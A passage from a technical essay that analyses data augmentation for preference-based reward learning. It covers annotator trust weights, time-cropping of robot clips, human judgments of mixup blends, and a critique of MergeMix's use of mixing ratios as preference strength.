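The other was the method of Hosseini and colleagues themselves, which learns how far to trust each annotator. It multiplies the margin by a trust value $\alpha_k$ for annotator $k$:

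$$P_k(A\succ B)=\sigma\bigl(\alpha_k\,m\bigr).$$

A value of 1 gives the ordinary Bradley–Terry model, and a value of 0 means the annotator's answers are random. If the value is −1 and the margin is 2, the model predicts the annotator will pick the better clip 12% of the time. Answers from someone who is always wrong then become as useful as answers from someone who is always right. Blending can't do this because it ignores who gave each label.

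They also varied the number of comparisons and the mix of annotators in a walking task, which roughly tests the claim that random mistakes average out. With two reliable annotators and three who answered at random, about 30% of labels were false. The robot scored 272 with 1,000 comparisons and 942 with 10,000, close to what it achieved when all five annotators were reliable. When the other three were always wrong, most labels were false, and the score fell from 28 to 14 as the number of comparisons rose. These tests used the method with trust values, so they are evidence about the mistakes rather than blending.

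More data did not always help, even when most labels were correct. With two reliable annotators, two random ones and one who was always wrong, the score was 829 with 5,000 comparisons but only 66 with 10,000. Hosseini and colleagues suggest that early errors in a reward model can misdirect the robot, so that later comparisons are of less useful behaviour. The calculations above leave out this effect because they treat the dataset as fixed.

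Real mistakes also tend to follow a pattern. Suppose annotators regularly mistake a fast, clumsy gait for a good one. Random pairing still puts those mistakes in the same share of blends, but they all bias the learned reward in the same direction, so they neither cancel out nor look like noise. A network can learn "fast is good" from the blends just as it could from the original comparisons. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studied mistakes that depend on features of the behaviour and found that, with such mistakes, a method designed to resist noise can do worse than one with no protection.

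### Cropping clips in time

Cropping avoids the problem of impossible postures because every new clip shows something the robot did. Park and colleagues crop a comparison as follows:

1. Pick a length shorter than the original clips.
2. Pick a starting point in the first clip and, separately, one in the second.
3. Cut a piece of the chosen length from each clip.
4. Give the new pair the original label.

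The two pieces have to be the same length because the reward of a clip is the sum of the rewards of its steps. If most steps had a positive reward, a longer piece would tend to win just by being longer.

Cropping assumes that a person would keep the same preference if both clips were slightly shifted or shortened. Adding noise relies on a similar vicinal assumption, but here a clip's neighbours are the shorter clips inside it.

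*SURF* combines cropping with using the reward model's own predictions to label pairs of clips that nobody has compared, but only when the model is more than 99% or 99.9% confident, depending on the task. Under the Bradley–Terry model, those thresholds correspond to margins of 4.6 and 6.9. On one robot-arm task, the full method reached a success rate of nearly 100% with a few hundred comparisons, while PEBBLE reached about 50%. Cropping accounts for an unknown part of that difference.

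In *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2023) used cropping without the self-labelled pairs. They also cropped more heavily, with an augmentation ratio of 20, whereas *SURF* takes one crop from a comparison at a time. When they added the parts of their method one by one, cropping improved the results on most tasks but not all. Most of the method's advantage came from other changes, such as asking only about the robot's recent behaviour.

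Twenty crops of one comparison still contain only one judgment. If the annotator made a mistake, it is at full strength in all twenty, whereas a blend would have diluted it. The cropping itself can add more false labels. If 10% of the original labels are false and cropping reverses the true preference in another 10% of cases, independently of the mistakes, then 18% of the cropped labels are false. (In 1% of cases, the two errors cancel.)

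### When a crop reverses the preference

Suppose a robot arm has to pick up a cup. In clip A it approaches slowly and grasps the cup at the last moment. In clip B it approaches quickly but knocks the cup over at the end.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward in clip A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 10 |
| Reward in clip B | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 8 |

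The margin is 2, so people prefer A 88 times in 100. Cropping both clips to their first four steps leaves A with a total of 4 and B with a total of 8, so people would prefer A's crop only 2 times in 100. The training data would still record A as better.

The two clips can be cropped from different starting points, so there are four ways to crop them to four steps each. The preference reverses in the two where A loses its last step. With three-step crops, it reverses in six of the nine possible pairs.

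A crop keeps the preference if the margin is large compared with what the missing steps could contribute. Suppose cropping removes $k$ steps from each clip, and the highest possible reward for a step exceeds the lowest by $w$. The removed steps can account for at most $kw$ of the margin, so the crops have a margin of at least

$$m-kw ,$$

and the label is right whenever $m>kw$. For the cup, $k=1$, $w=6$ and $m=2$, so the label isn't safe. If clips of 50 steps lose 5 steps each and rewards range from 0 to 1, any margin above 5 is safe. As with added noise, an ordinary comparison does not include the margin, so a researcher can't tell which labels pass this test.

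Cropping works best when one clip is better by about the same amount throughout. The clip described earlier that is better by 0.08 at each of 25 steps has a margin of 2. Any 20-step crop of that pair has a margin of 1.6, so people would still prefer the better clip 83 times in 100. Steady walking is close to this case. Cropping works less well for tasks in which a robot succeeds or fails at a particular moment, including many that people want robot arms to do.

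Random cropping also changes how much each step counts. A five-step clip has three possible three-step crops. All three contain the middle step, but only one contains the first step and only one the last, so over many crops the last step affects the training labels a third as often as the middle one. In the cup example, even four-step crops reverse the preference on average, with an average total of 6.5 for A and 7 for B.

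### How people judge sequences

Park et al. and Hu et al. replaced the human annotator with a program that chose the clip with the higher total true reward. This makes experiments quick and easy to score, but it also guarantees that preferences follow the sum of rewards. People may judge a sequence differently, and cropping can then go wrong in ways that such a program would never reveal.

In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues, 1993), volunteers held one hand in painfully cold water, at 14°C, for 60 seconds. They did the same with the other hand, but then kept it in the water for another 30 seconds while the temperature rose slowly to 15°C, which was still unpleasant but less so. When they had to choose which trial to repeat, most chose the longer one.

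Adding up momentary discomfort can't explain this preference, because the longer trial contained all the discomfort of the shorter one plus more. Kahneman and colleagues concluded that people judge such an experience largely by its most intense moment and its end, and give little weight to how long it lasts, a pattern now known as the peak-end rule. Cutting the last 30 seconds from the longer trial would make it the same as the shorter one, so the preference would disappear, but a cropping method would still record the preference.

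If people judge robot clips in the same way, random cropping weights the steps the wrong way round, because it counts the last step least often. But people in the cold-water study felt the pain themselves, and robot clips last only a second or two, so the effect could be much weaker when someone watches a clip with the task in mind. Designers of simulated annotators have taken the possibility seriously. Hosseini and colleagues note that the benchmark B-Pref includes a discount factor to represent short-sighted judgments of segments.

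Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) proposed another alternative to the sum in *Models of Human Preference for Learning Reward Functions*. They argued that people judge a segment by its regret, meaning how far the robot's choices fell short of the best ones available. When actions have predictable results, this is

$$\text{regret}=V^*(s_{\text{start}})-\Bigl[\sum_t r_t+V^*(s_{\text{end}})\Bigr],$$

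where $V^*(s)$ is the total reward that the best possible behaviour would collect from state $s$ onwards. In their tests, regret predicted real people's preferences better than summed reward did.

Suppose every step costs a robot 1 point until it reaches a goal. Robot A starts 10 steps away and walks straight towards the goal for five steps. Robot B starts 3 steps away, takes two steps towards the goal and then three back, ending 4 steps away. Both have a summed reward of −5, so the usual model predicts a tie, but most people would say that A did better. A's regret is $-10-(-5-5)=0$ and B's is $-3-(-5-4)=6$.

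Regret also adds up over the steps, and each step away from the goal adds 2 here. Cropping can therefore still produce wrong labels. If we crop both clips to their first two steps, neither robot has made a mistake, so the crops are tied even though A is labelled as better. But no crop can reverse this preference, because A never makes a mistake. If A had taken one step back, a crop containing that step would have more regret than B's first two steps, and the label would be wrong.

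Knox and colleagues argued in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (2023) that if people do judge by regret, a reward model that assumes they judge by summed reward approximately learns how much worse each action is than the best one, rather than the reward itself. They found that this does little harm if one avoids a particular pitfall, so the usual model can still be useful when it is wrong about how people judge.

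Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) found in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* that training people, or changing the question they answer, can bring their preferences closer to the model a researcher plans to use. A researcher who plans to crop clips could therefore ask people to judge the whole movement rather than how it ends. Their answers would then be closer to a sum over the clip, but a crop could still leave out the moment that decided the preference.

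## People asked to judge mixed images

Nobody has checked the labels that the robot methods give to blends, but Collins and colleagues checked mixup's labels by showing people blended pictures and comparing their answers with the mixing ratio. They used CIFAR-10, a set of low-resolution pictures in ten classes, and averaged pairs pixel by pixel, so each blend looks like one photograph laid over another.

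### Choosing the halfway picture

In the first experiment, 70 people looked at blends of 249 pairs of pictures. Each pair came in eleven versions, with mixing ratios from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. Participants knew which two classes were blended, such as a horse and an airplane, and picked the version they thought 100 other people would see as an even mixture. Forty-five participants stepped through the versions in order, starting near one end or the other. They could have found the middle by counting key presses, so the other 25 saw all eleven versions at once in random order.

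For the typical pair, the midpoint participants chose averaged close to 0.5, but many individual choices were not close to it. Nine pairs had a preferred midpoint at least 0.15 from 0.5 in every version of the experiment, and 101 pairs did in at least one version. The figure of 101 probably includes a good deal of noise, because only about three people judged each pair in each version, and participants' choices typically moved by 0.1 when they saw the same pair again. The nine pairs are better evidence that some blends really look lopsided.

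### Guessing the mixing ratio

In the second experiment, Collins and colleagues reversed the task. They showed 81 people one blend at a time and named its two classes. Participants used one slider to estimate the mixture and another to give their confidence, again predicting what other people would answer. The set of 2,070 blends had 46 for each of the 45 possible pairs of classes and used mixing ratios of 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9.

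People's median estimates, plotted against the true ratio, followed an S-shaped curve that was steeper in the middle than near the ends. If people agreed with mixup, the plot would be a straight line. The median estimate for 50/50 blends was about 0.5, as in the first experiment, but answers varied widely and the shape of the curve differed between pairs of classes. People judged one 50/50 blend of a bird and a cat to be 0.99 bird, and a 50/50 blend of a car and a bird to be 0.87 car. They put the dog's share at 0.42 in a blend that was a quarter dog and three quarters airplane.

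One picture can dominate a blend because of how vision works. *Perceptual Dominance in Brief Presentations of Mixed Images* (Gruber, Haruvi and colleagues, 2018) found that people who briefly see a mixture of two images tend to perceive only one. Participants in the mixup study had longer to look, typically about eight seconds, so this can only be part of the explanation.

For a few pairs of classes, the average estimate even fell as the true share rose. Collins and colleagues warn against reading much into these results, because each pair had fewer than 50 blends and a single odd picture could cause a reversal.

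People were least confident about even blends, where mixup most needs a label. Their confidence averaged 0.63 for these, compared with 0.72 for ratios of 0.25 and 0.75 and 0.79 for ratios of 0.1 and 0.9. They were also less confident when both original pictures were hard to classify, but that difficulty did not predict how far their estimates would be from the true ratio.

Because participants were told the two classes, every answer was a mixture of those two. In a small follow-up, eight people gave probabilities for what 100 of the blends showed, without knowing which classes had been blended. On average, 38.3% of the probability went to classes that were not in the blend. Part of this comes from the scoring, which spread some probability over any class that a participant had not ruled out. Still, the result is the human counterpart of manifold intrusion, in which a blend of two classes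 looks like a third.

### What the S-shaped curve rules out

Psychologists had found similar curves long before mixup. In categorical perception, people experience a gradual change as a fairly sudden switch from one category to another. They also tell two items apart more easily when the items are on opposite sides of the boundary than when they are equally far apart on the same side. *A review of empirical evidence on different uncanny valley hypotheses* lists four studies that found such a boundary in series of pictures blending artificial faces into human ones. Three of them also found that people were best at telling faces apart across the boundary. Researchers have reported related effects for vowels and three-dimensional shapes.

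A simple S-shaped curve for the perceived share of the first picture is

$$g(\lambda)=\sigma\bigl(M(2\lambda-1)\bigr),$$

where $M$ sets how sharp the switch is. With $M=4$, people would describe a blend with a ratio of 0.75 as 0.88 of the first picture, and one with a ratio of 0.25 as 0.12. Mixup's labels would be wrong by 0.13 in both cases. But the curve always rises, so a blend with more of the first picture still looks more like it. If value behaved in the same way, the S-shaped curve would damage the assumption that reward is linear and spare betweenness.

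It may not be strong evidence against linearity, either. The formula for $g$ is the logistic function of a score that is linear in $\lambda$, and the Bradley–Terry model uses the same function to turn a linear reward into probabilities. If the estimates are more like probabilities than amounts, they show that linear labels are wrong, but the underlying score could still be linear. Participants estimated a mixing ratio and did not choose between items, so the data are consistent with reading the estimates as either probabilities or amounts.

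### Training on people's answers

Collins and colleagues then trained image classifiers on 7,000 ordinary pictures and the 2,070 blends, changing only the labels on the blends. They used three measures, for which lower is better: the cross-entropy between the classifiers' predictions and labels from many people, the calibration error (the mismatch between a classifier's confidence and how often it is right), and the error under small, deliberately misleading changes to the pictures.

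| Labels on the blends | Cross-entropy | Error under attack | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No blends in training | 2.02 | 13.12 | 0.28 |
| Random | 2.11 | 12.81 | 0.24 |
| Equal probability for every class | 2.16 | 12.71 | 0.25 |
| Mixup | 1.65 | 10.62 | 0.23 |
| People's average estimate | 1.78 | 11.69 | 0.24 |
| People's estimate, softened by their confidence | 1.48 | 8.89 | 0.19 |

Replacing mixup's labels with people's estimates made all three results slightly worse, though the margins of error for cross-entropy and for error under attack overlap. Another version also used people's confidence, spreading more of a blend's label evenly across all ten classes when people were less sure about it. Its results were better than mixup's, most clearly for calibration.

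Collins and colleagues softened the labels heavily, by $50\times0.0001^{\omega}$ for a confidence of $\omega$. If we add that amount to each of the ten classes and rescale, as is usual, a blend with a confidence of 0.79 has about a quarter of its label spread evenly, and one with a confidence of 0.63 has three fifths. They did not soften the ordinary mixup labels by a similar amount for comparison, so some of the benefit may come from softer labels in general rather than from knowing which blends people found confusing. Softness alone isn't enough, though, because giving every class equal probability did not help.

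The second test was closer to how people use mixup. Collins and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve to the estimates for each pair of classes and used the curves to label new blends throughout training. Cross-entropy was 1.16 with the fitted curves and 1.15 with standard mixup, and the calibration error was 0.10 for both. The error under attack was 7.32 with the curves and 7.46 without, but each figure has a margin of error of more than 2, so the difference is no real evidence of greater robustness. The curves left out people's confidence, the part that had helped in the first test. The result agrees with the earlier finding that mixup works about as well when the labels and inputs are mixed in different ratios.

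### When people judge value instead of category

Applying these results to preferences is risky. The pictures are tiny, and pixel averages look like nothing in the real world. Most importantly, participants judged what the blends were made of rather than how good they were, and a picture can become steadily more like a cat without becoming steadily better or worse.

How easily people can categorize a blended face and how attractive they find it can differ widely. In *Easy on the eyes, or hard to categorize*, Halberstadt and Winkielman (2014) turned one woman's face into another's in 26 small steps, matching corresponding points so that the blends looked realistic and not like double exposures. 105 students first learned to sort the blends into two "families", one for each original face, and later rated their attractiveness from 1 to 9. The blends nearest the middle took over 200 milliseconds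 longer to sort than the originals, but people who only rated the faces scored these blends more than a full point higher than either original.

This is the same pattern as the earlier salt preference, here measured in people. Betweenness and linearity both fail, even though the faces change smoothly from one to the other. But in a second experiment, one of two pairs gave a nearly straight line, apparently because one of the originals was unusually attractive.

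When Halberstadt and Winkielman had some participants rate each face on one of two scales, depending on its family, the participants had to classify the face first, and the peak in the middle largely disappeared. The researchers also describe an earlier experiment with blends of two celebrities. People who did not know the celebrities preferred the blends to the originals, while people who knew them well preferred the originals. No fixed rule based on the mixing ratio can reproduce both groups' preferences.

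Other judgments do move in one direction from one end of a blend to the other. In *Perceptual discrimination difficulty and familiarity in the Uncanny Valley*, people rated how familiar or strange they found faces on a path from a computer-generated avatar to a human. The average rating was 1.93 near the avatar end, 3.00 in the middle and 3.68 near the human end. A straight line would have put the middle at 2.8, so linearity is a fair approximation here. We can't predict from the mathematics of blending whether answers to a question will behave like familiarity or like attractiveness.

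### The same test for preferences

A preference version of the experiment would ask whether people agree with the comparisons that interpolation creates. For chatbot answers, it could work like this:

1. Take pairs of answers to the same request, and collect enough judgments on each pair to know which answer wins and by how much.
2. Make readable answers at several mixing ratios between the winner and the loser.
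3. Show each new answer to other people beside the winner or the loser, in random order, without saying which is the blend.
4. For each ratio, plot how many people prefer the winner to the blend, and how many prefer the blend to the loser.

Unlike the participants in the picture experiments, these people should not know how the answers were produced, because knowing would suggest to them where the blend ought to rank.

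The two percentages together distinguish the possible outcomes. The table assumes a reward of 2 for the winner, a reward of 0 for the loser and a mixing ratio of 0.75.

| What happens to the blend | Its reward | Prefer winner to blend | Prefer blend to loser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward is linear | 1.5 | 62% | 82% |
| Reward follows an S-shaped curve | 1.8 | 55% | 86% |
| The blend is better than both | 2.5 | 38% | 92% |
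| The blend is garbled | −1 | 95% | 27% |

Betweenness predicts that both percentages will be above 50, whatever the ratio. Linearity predicts the particular values in the first row.

With $n$ independent judgments and a true share of $p$, the standard error of the observed share is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}\le\frac{0.5}{\sqrt n}.$$

With 400 judgments at one ratio, the standard error is at most 2.5 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of about 5 points either way. That is enough to show that a share of 62% is above one half, and usually to distinguish it from 55%. Ratios near the ends of the range need more judgments. At a ratio of 0.95, linearity predicts that only 52.5% of people will prefer the winner to the blend, and even 1,600 judgments would put that just two standard errors above one half. Testing nine ratios with 400 judgments for each of the two comparisons would take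 7,200 judgments.

Real judgments, however, are not independent. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) reports comparisons of 60 pairs of stories by seven annotators, analyzed with a statistical model that allows for correlation between judgments of the same pair or by the same person. If 400 judgments cover 40 pairs of answers, with ten judgments each and a correlation of 0.2 between judgments of the same pair, the variance is $1+9\times0.2=2.8$ times what it would be if the judgments were independent, and the standard error rises from 2.5 to 4.2 percentage points.

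Using 400 different pairs and asking about each only once would avoid most of this, but the average might then be badly misleading. Suppose half of the blends are better than both originals and the other half are garbled, as in the last two rows of the table. Averaged over all the blends, 67% of people would prefer the winner to the blend and 60% would prefer the blend to the loser. Both figures are above one half, as betweenness predicts, even though no blend ranks between its originals. The picture experiments had a milder version of this problem, since the average midpoint was right but some individual pairs were far off. The preference test therefore needs many pairs and repeated judgments of at least some of them.

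People's answers will also be noisy, because comparisons with a blend are usually close. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared the same chatbot answers again after three days. They preferred the same answer 73.9% of the time if they had first called it much better, but only 58.6% if they had called it slightly better. The second figure comes from just 29 comparisons, but it suggests that a person's answer to a close comparison only modestly predicts their answer the next time.

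### Making intermediate answers that people can read

The second step is the harder problem. Pathak and colleagues found that the midpoint of two embeddings seldom decodes into an average of the two meanings. Even when the meaning moves in the right direction, it moves in jumps. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives the example of moving from "I like to run in the park" to "I like to walk in the library". The decoded sentence was still the first one a quarter of the way along, "I like to walk in the park" halfway, and already the final sentence at three quarters. A plot of people's preferences against $\lambda$ would therefore change in steps, and some participants would be asked to compare two identical sentences.

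Other methods can turn a blend into text. *SMOTExT* (2025) interpolates between the embeddings of two texts and has a language model write a text from the result. *Efficient Embedding-based Synthetic Data Generation for Complex Reasoning Tasks* (2026) averages the embeddings of two examples inside a language model and prompts the model to copy out the average. Both methods are meant to produce extra training examples, which only need to be fluent and varied. In the preference test, the text must also correspond to the right point on the line.

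Some interpolated points may not correspond to any text. *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous* (2025) blended the embeddings of words for apples and bananas and asked a model to repeat the resulting "word". The model's output did not favour any third word that might lie between them. A reward model could score such a point, and training could give it a label, but there would be no text to show a person. A researcher could embed each decoded text again and discard those that land far from the intended point. However, interpolation would probably work best for the remaining texts, so people's agreement with their labels would overstate how often interpolated labels are right.

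Steering a language model avoids the decoding problem, because the model writes ordinary text at every setting. In *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models*, Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues (2026) computed a direction for each of six emotions. They took the model's average internal activity on texts with that emotion and subtracted its average on texts with other emotions. They then added between 0 and 0.35 times this direction to the model's activity while it wrote its answers, and 190 people rated the results on scales from 0 to 7. The study collected more than 7,000 ratings, which makes it about as large as the preference test would need to be.

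Ratings of disgust rose from 0.75 without steering to 4.86 at the strongest setting, and ratings of fear rose almost as much. Ratings of joy rose from 2.57 to 4.63 at a strength of 0.30, then fell to 3.83 at 0.35. On average, raters found texts from partway along a straight line more joyful than the texts at either end. The texts also became harder to understand at strengths above about 0.15, so if readers want a text to be both cheerful and clear, their preference could peak well before joy does. One person's ratings were not very reliable, but averages over ten people were reliable for every emotion except surprise.

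These were ratings of emotion and clarity, not of preference between answers. The line started at an ordinary answer and extended outward instead of connecting two answers that people had judged. *Psychological Steering in LLMs* (2025) did use pairwise choices between texts steered at different strengths, but the raters were the researchers, and they judged how expressive and fluent the texts were.

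*Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026) is closer in another respect, because it asked people to check preference labels that no person had given. Language models had ranked corrections of ungrammatical sentences, with three judgments per pair, and four people then compared 100 of the pairs. The people reached a consensus on only 31 of the pairs where the models' judgments were unanimous (62%) and 19 of those where they were split (38%). The label matched that consensus in 77.4% of the 31 pairs and 57.9% of the 19. The check was straightforward because both items in every pair were real sentences, whereas to check an interpolated label, someone would first have to produce the sentence in the middle.

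## Using the mixing ratio as the strength of a preference

Pictures are much easier to blend than sentences, and a model that answers questions about pictures will respond to a blended one too. *MergeMix* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses such blends to create comparisons for multimodal models, which read images as well as text. The method starts with a picture, a question and a reference answer, and replaces part of the picture with part of another. It treats the clean picture as the winner and the blend as the loser, and uses the mixing ratio to set how much better the winner should be.

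No person ranked these training pairs, so both the preference and its strength come from how Jin and colleagues built the data. Having a measure of preference strength without collecting it separately would be useful if the measure were right.

### Blending by patches

Their main test model, LLaVA-v1.5-7B, divides a picture into 576 patches and represents each one as a vector, called a token. MergeMix blends two pictures in three steps:

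1. A vision model processes the first picture and merges similar tokens, so that patches showing the same thing form a group. It also gives each group an attention score, which reflects how much the group influences the model's output.
2. The procedure copies these scores back to the original patches.
3. For a mixing ratio $\lambda$, the blend keeps the share $\lambda$ of patches with the highest scores and fills the remaining positions from the second picture.

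At a ratio of 0.75, the blend has 432 patches from the first picture and 144 from the second. It looks like a patchwork, whereas the averaged pictures that Collins and colleagues showed people looked like double exposures.

These blends are good training data for image classifiers. On CIFAR-100, one network's accuracy was 65.8% without blending, 70.0% with ordinary mixup and 78.7% with MergeMix. But a classifier's label for a blend is a mixture of two classes, and doesn't indicate which picture is better.

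### How the ratio enters the loss

For multimodal models, Jin and colleagues adapt SimPO, a method that trains a language model directly on comparisons without a separate reward model. The reward of an answer is its average log-probability per token, multiplied by a constant $\beta$. Write $x$ for the question with the clean picture, $\hat x$ for the same question with the blend, $y$ for the reference answer and $|y|$ for its number of tokens. The loss is

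$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y|}\log\pi(y\mid x)-\frac{\beta}{|y|}\log\pi(y\mid\hat x)-(1-\hat\lambda)\right),$$

where $\pi$ is the model's probability and $\hat\lambda$ is an adjusted version of the mixing ratio.

Both terms score the same reference answer, although Jin and colleagues describe the pair as a preferred and a non-preferred response. Training therefore makes that answer more likely given the clean picture than given the blend. They also add the usual fine-tuning loss, which makes the answer more likely given the clean picture.

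Without the last term, this would be the Bradley–Terry loss from earlier. The last term is a margin that the winner has to exceed, and it grows as more of the picture disappears. According to *Preference Tuning with MergeMix*, a web page about the method, a nearly intact picture is hard to tell from the original, so keeping the margin small in that case avoids overtraining on trivial differences.

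Suppose $\beta=2$ and the reference answer has an average log-probability of −0.8 per token with the clean picture and −1.1 with the blend. The margin is $2\times0.3=0.6$. The table shows how the loss behaves at that margin for two mixing ratios. The last column gives the steepness of the loss, which is how hard training pushes the margin up.

| Adjusted ratio | Required margin | Loss | Steepness |
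|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.54 |

The heavier blend produces a gradient about 40% larger. Both pairs still produce a gradient after reaching the required margin, because the loss keeps falling as the margin grows. A soft label would give the margin a finite target, but here the ratio affects only the size of the gradient.

### The adjusted ratio

Jin and colleagues adjust the share of patches before using it in the loss. They draw a random number from a normal distribution, subtract the smallest draw, divide by the range of the draws and clip the result to lie between 0 and 1. In the paper, the mean of the distribution is the share of tokens left after merging. The spread is the number of patches selected divided by the number in the mask, a ratio that is always 1. Taken literally, these definitions mean that the adjusted ratio does not depend on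 the mixing ratio.

On a conference poster, Jin and colleagues instead set the mean to the share of patches kept and the spread to the share of tokens merged. That would tie the ratio to the blend, but subtracting the minimum and dividing by the range removes any mean and spread the draws have in common. If every blend in a batch keeps the same share of the first picture, the adjusted ratios will look the same whether that share is 90% or 25%.

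The adjustment improved image classification, raising one network's accuracy from 76.5% to 78.7% and another's from 76.5% to 77.0%. But the mixing ratio is only meaningful as a measure of preference strength if it tracks how much of the picture remains. I will assume that it does for the rest of the argument.

### Order and scale

Using the ratio in this way assumes that the reference answer suits the clean picture better than the blend, and that it suits the blend less as more of the picture is replaced. It also assumes that the drop in reward is proportional to $1-\lambda$, so that replacing half of the picture lowers the reward twice as much as replacing a quarter.

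The mixing ratio can rank preferences correctly by strength even when its scale is wrong. In all three cases in the table, the reward drops further as the share replaced grows, but the drop is proportional to that share in the first case, to its square in the second and to its square root in the third.

| Share of the picture kept | Proportional drop | Drop that starts slowly | Drop that starts fast |
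|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.50 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.71 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.87 |

MergeMix replaces the patches with the lowest attention scores first. For a question about the main object, the drop would probably start slowly, since the first patches replaced are mostly background. For a question about the background, the drop would be more like the one in the last column.

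The effect of a given ratio also depends on the length of the answer. With $\beta=2$ and an adjusted ratio of 0.5, the required margin corresponds to a difference of 0.25 in the average log-probability per token. To meet it, a two-token answer must be about 1.6 times as likely with the clean picture as with the blend, while a 20-token answer must be about 150 times as likely. Dividing by length is normal in SimPO, but it makes a given preference strength hard to interpret across questions.

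### Scores from model judges

To check whether the ratio reflects preference, Jin and colleagues asked six multimodal models to give reward scores to pairs mixed at different ratios. The models were Grok-3, Doubao-Seed-1.6, a version of Doubao that reasons step by step, Qwen3-VL-Plus-32B, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Gemini-2.5. The comparison also included a "human-expert baseline". Scores rose with the mixing ratio for nearly all of them, and Jin and colleagues concluded that the ratio is an "interpretable proxy for preference supervision". They do not state how many pairs were scored or how many experts took part.

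The rising scores are evidence for the order assumption, at least on average. They are weak evidence for the scale assumption, because all three columns in the table above would produce a rising curve. Even a perfectly straight line of scores would not confirm the scale assumption, because a judge's step from 4 to 5 need not represent the same difference in preference as a step from 8 to 9.

Choices would be more informative than scores. Judges could compare the model's answers to the clean and blended pictures without knowing which was which. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds of choosing the clean picture's answer should be in the ratio 1:2:3 when the blends keep 75%, 50% and 25% of the picture. If the margins were 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, judges would choose that answer 56%, 62% and 68% of the time. The log-odds may not rise in a straight line, since people's estimates of the mixing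 ratio followed an S-shaped curve.

As with blended chatbot answers, a trend in the average can also hide many individual pairs that do not follow it.

### What the benchmark gains compare

MergeMix raised LLaVA's average score on nine benchmarks from 65.57 to 66.40, a gain of 0.83 points over the released model. Most of that gain came from fine-tuning. When Jin and colleagues fine-tuned the same model, including its vision encoder, without blending or ranking, it scored 66.31, so MergeMix added 0.09. For Qwen2.5-VL, the gain was 2.88 points, of which fine-tuning alone accounts for 2.47 (the published table prints 1.47, an arithmetic error). MergeMix's advantage over fine-tuning alone was larger, at 0.50 points, when the model trained with half of its image tokens.

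The four results for plain mixup (+0.05, −0.37, −0.45 and −0.32) come from one model tested with 100%, 75%, 50% and 25% of its image tokens, not from four strengths of mixup. Each result is the change relative to the released model using the same share of tokens. The results also don't isolate the effect of mixup, because this model also trained with the ranking loss. The code page for *MergeMix* (2025) has separate settings for the type of blend and the ranking loss, and its example run turns on both.

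| Image tokens used in the test | Released model | Fine-tuning only | Plain mixup with ranking | MergeMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 65.57 | 66.31 | 65.62 | 66.40 |
| 75% | 64.84 | 64.98 | 64.47 | 65.04 |
| 50% | 64.55 | 64.59 | 64.10 | 64.84 |
| 25% | 63.71 | 63.19 | 63.39 | 63.77 |

Plain mixup with ranking scored 0.69 points lower than fine-tuning alone in the full test and 0.20 points higher in the last one. MergeMix scored higher than plain mixup throughout this table, so the kind of blend seems to matter. But when the models trained with only a quarter of their image tokens, plain mixup scored higher than MergeMix in three of the four tests, including the full one (65.92 to 65.56). Plain mixup also had a lower calibration error than MergeMix on three of four benchmarks when both models trained with all the tokens.

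None of these comparisons isolates the mixing ratio as a measure of preference strength. The closest is an experiment with different ranking losses, in which Jin and colleagues compared MergeMix with ordinary SimPO on four benchmarks. MergeMix's scores (69.86, 57.56, 47.69 and 66.58) average 60.42, not the 61.29 reported. That is slightly below the 60.49 reported for ordinary SimPO, so there is no sign that the ratio improved the result.

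### When a blend leaves the answer intact

We can reasonably expect worse answers from a worse picture. If another image covers part of a street scene, the model has less evidence and is more likely to guess. The loss also has a sensible purpose that does not require anybody's preferences. It makes the reference answer less likely when the evidence for it is gone, which discourages the model from answering out of habit without using the picture.

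This depends on the blend removing something relevant to the question. MergeMix uses only the images, not the question, to choose which patches to keep. Suppose the question is "What is this animal?" and the picture shows a panda. With 60% of the patches kept, the panda's face will probably remain, since patches with high attention scores are removed last. "A panda" is then as good an answer as before, but the loss still uses a margin of 0.4.

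The loss pushes especially hard on pairs like this. If the reference answer is equally likely with both pictures, the margin is 0 and the steepness of the loss is 0.60. A pair with the same ratio whose blend did hide the animal might have a margin of 2 and a steepness of only 0.17, less than a third of the steepness for the pair whose preference is false. Training on enough pairs with false preferences could make the model less confident about objects that are plainly visible in a cluttered picture.

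The required margin can also be too small. If the question is about a small sign in the background, a blend that keeps 90% of the patches may lose the sign. The answer would then be a guess, but the required margin is only 0.1. The second picture can also supply the answer by accident. If someone asks whether there is a dog and both pictures contain one, "yes" remains correct at every ratio.

An illustrative example from Jin and colleagues shows how loose the connection can be. The question was about the landscape in a picture of elephants and what the elephants were doing. In the reference answer, the herd is crossing a dirt road in a forest. Given the clean picture, LLaVA described elephants walking and standing in a grassy area and did not mention a road. Given a blend with a ratio of 0.75, it described them crossing a dirt road with a forest in the background. The answer from the blend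 is much closer to the reference, so anyone ranking the two against the reference would prefer it.

Jin and colleagues' poster shows a half-and-half blend of a panda and a dog. The model's answer, which they label the loser, identifies the panda and adds that patches of a dog are visible. This answer accurately describes the blended image the model was given, though it is a worse description of the original picture.

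## Perturbing language-model embeddings to make new preference pairs

A model can answer a question about a patchwork picture, but there is often no sensible text halfway between two answers. LENS, which Tao and colleagues presented at NeurIPS 2025, avoids this problem by adding a little random noise to the embedding of each answer. It assumes that the noisy winner is still better than the noisy loser. This requires reward to change smoothly around the answers people judged, but not to be linear or even monotone between them.

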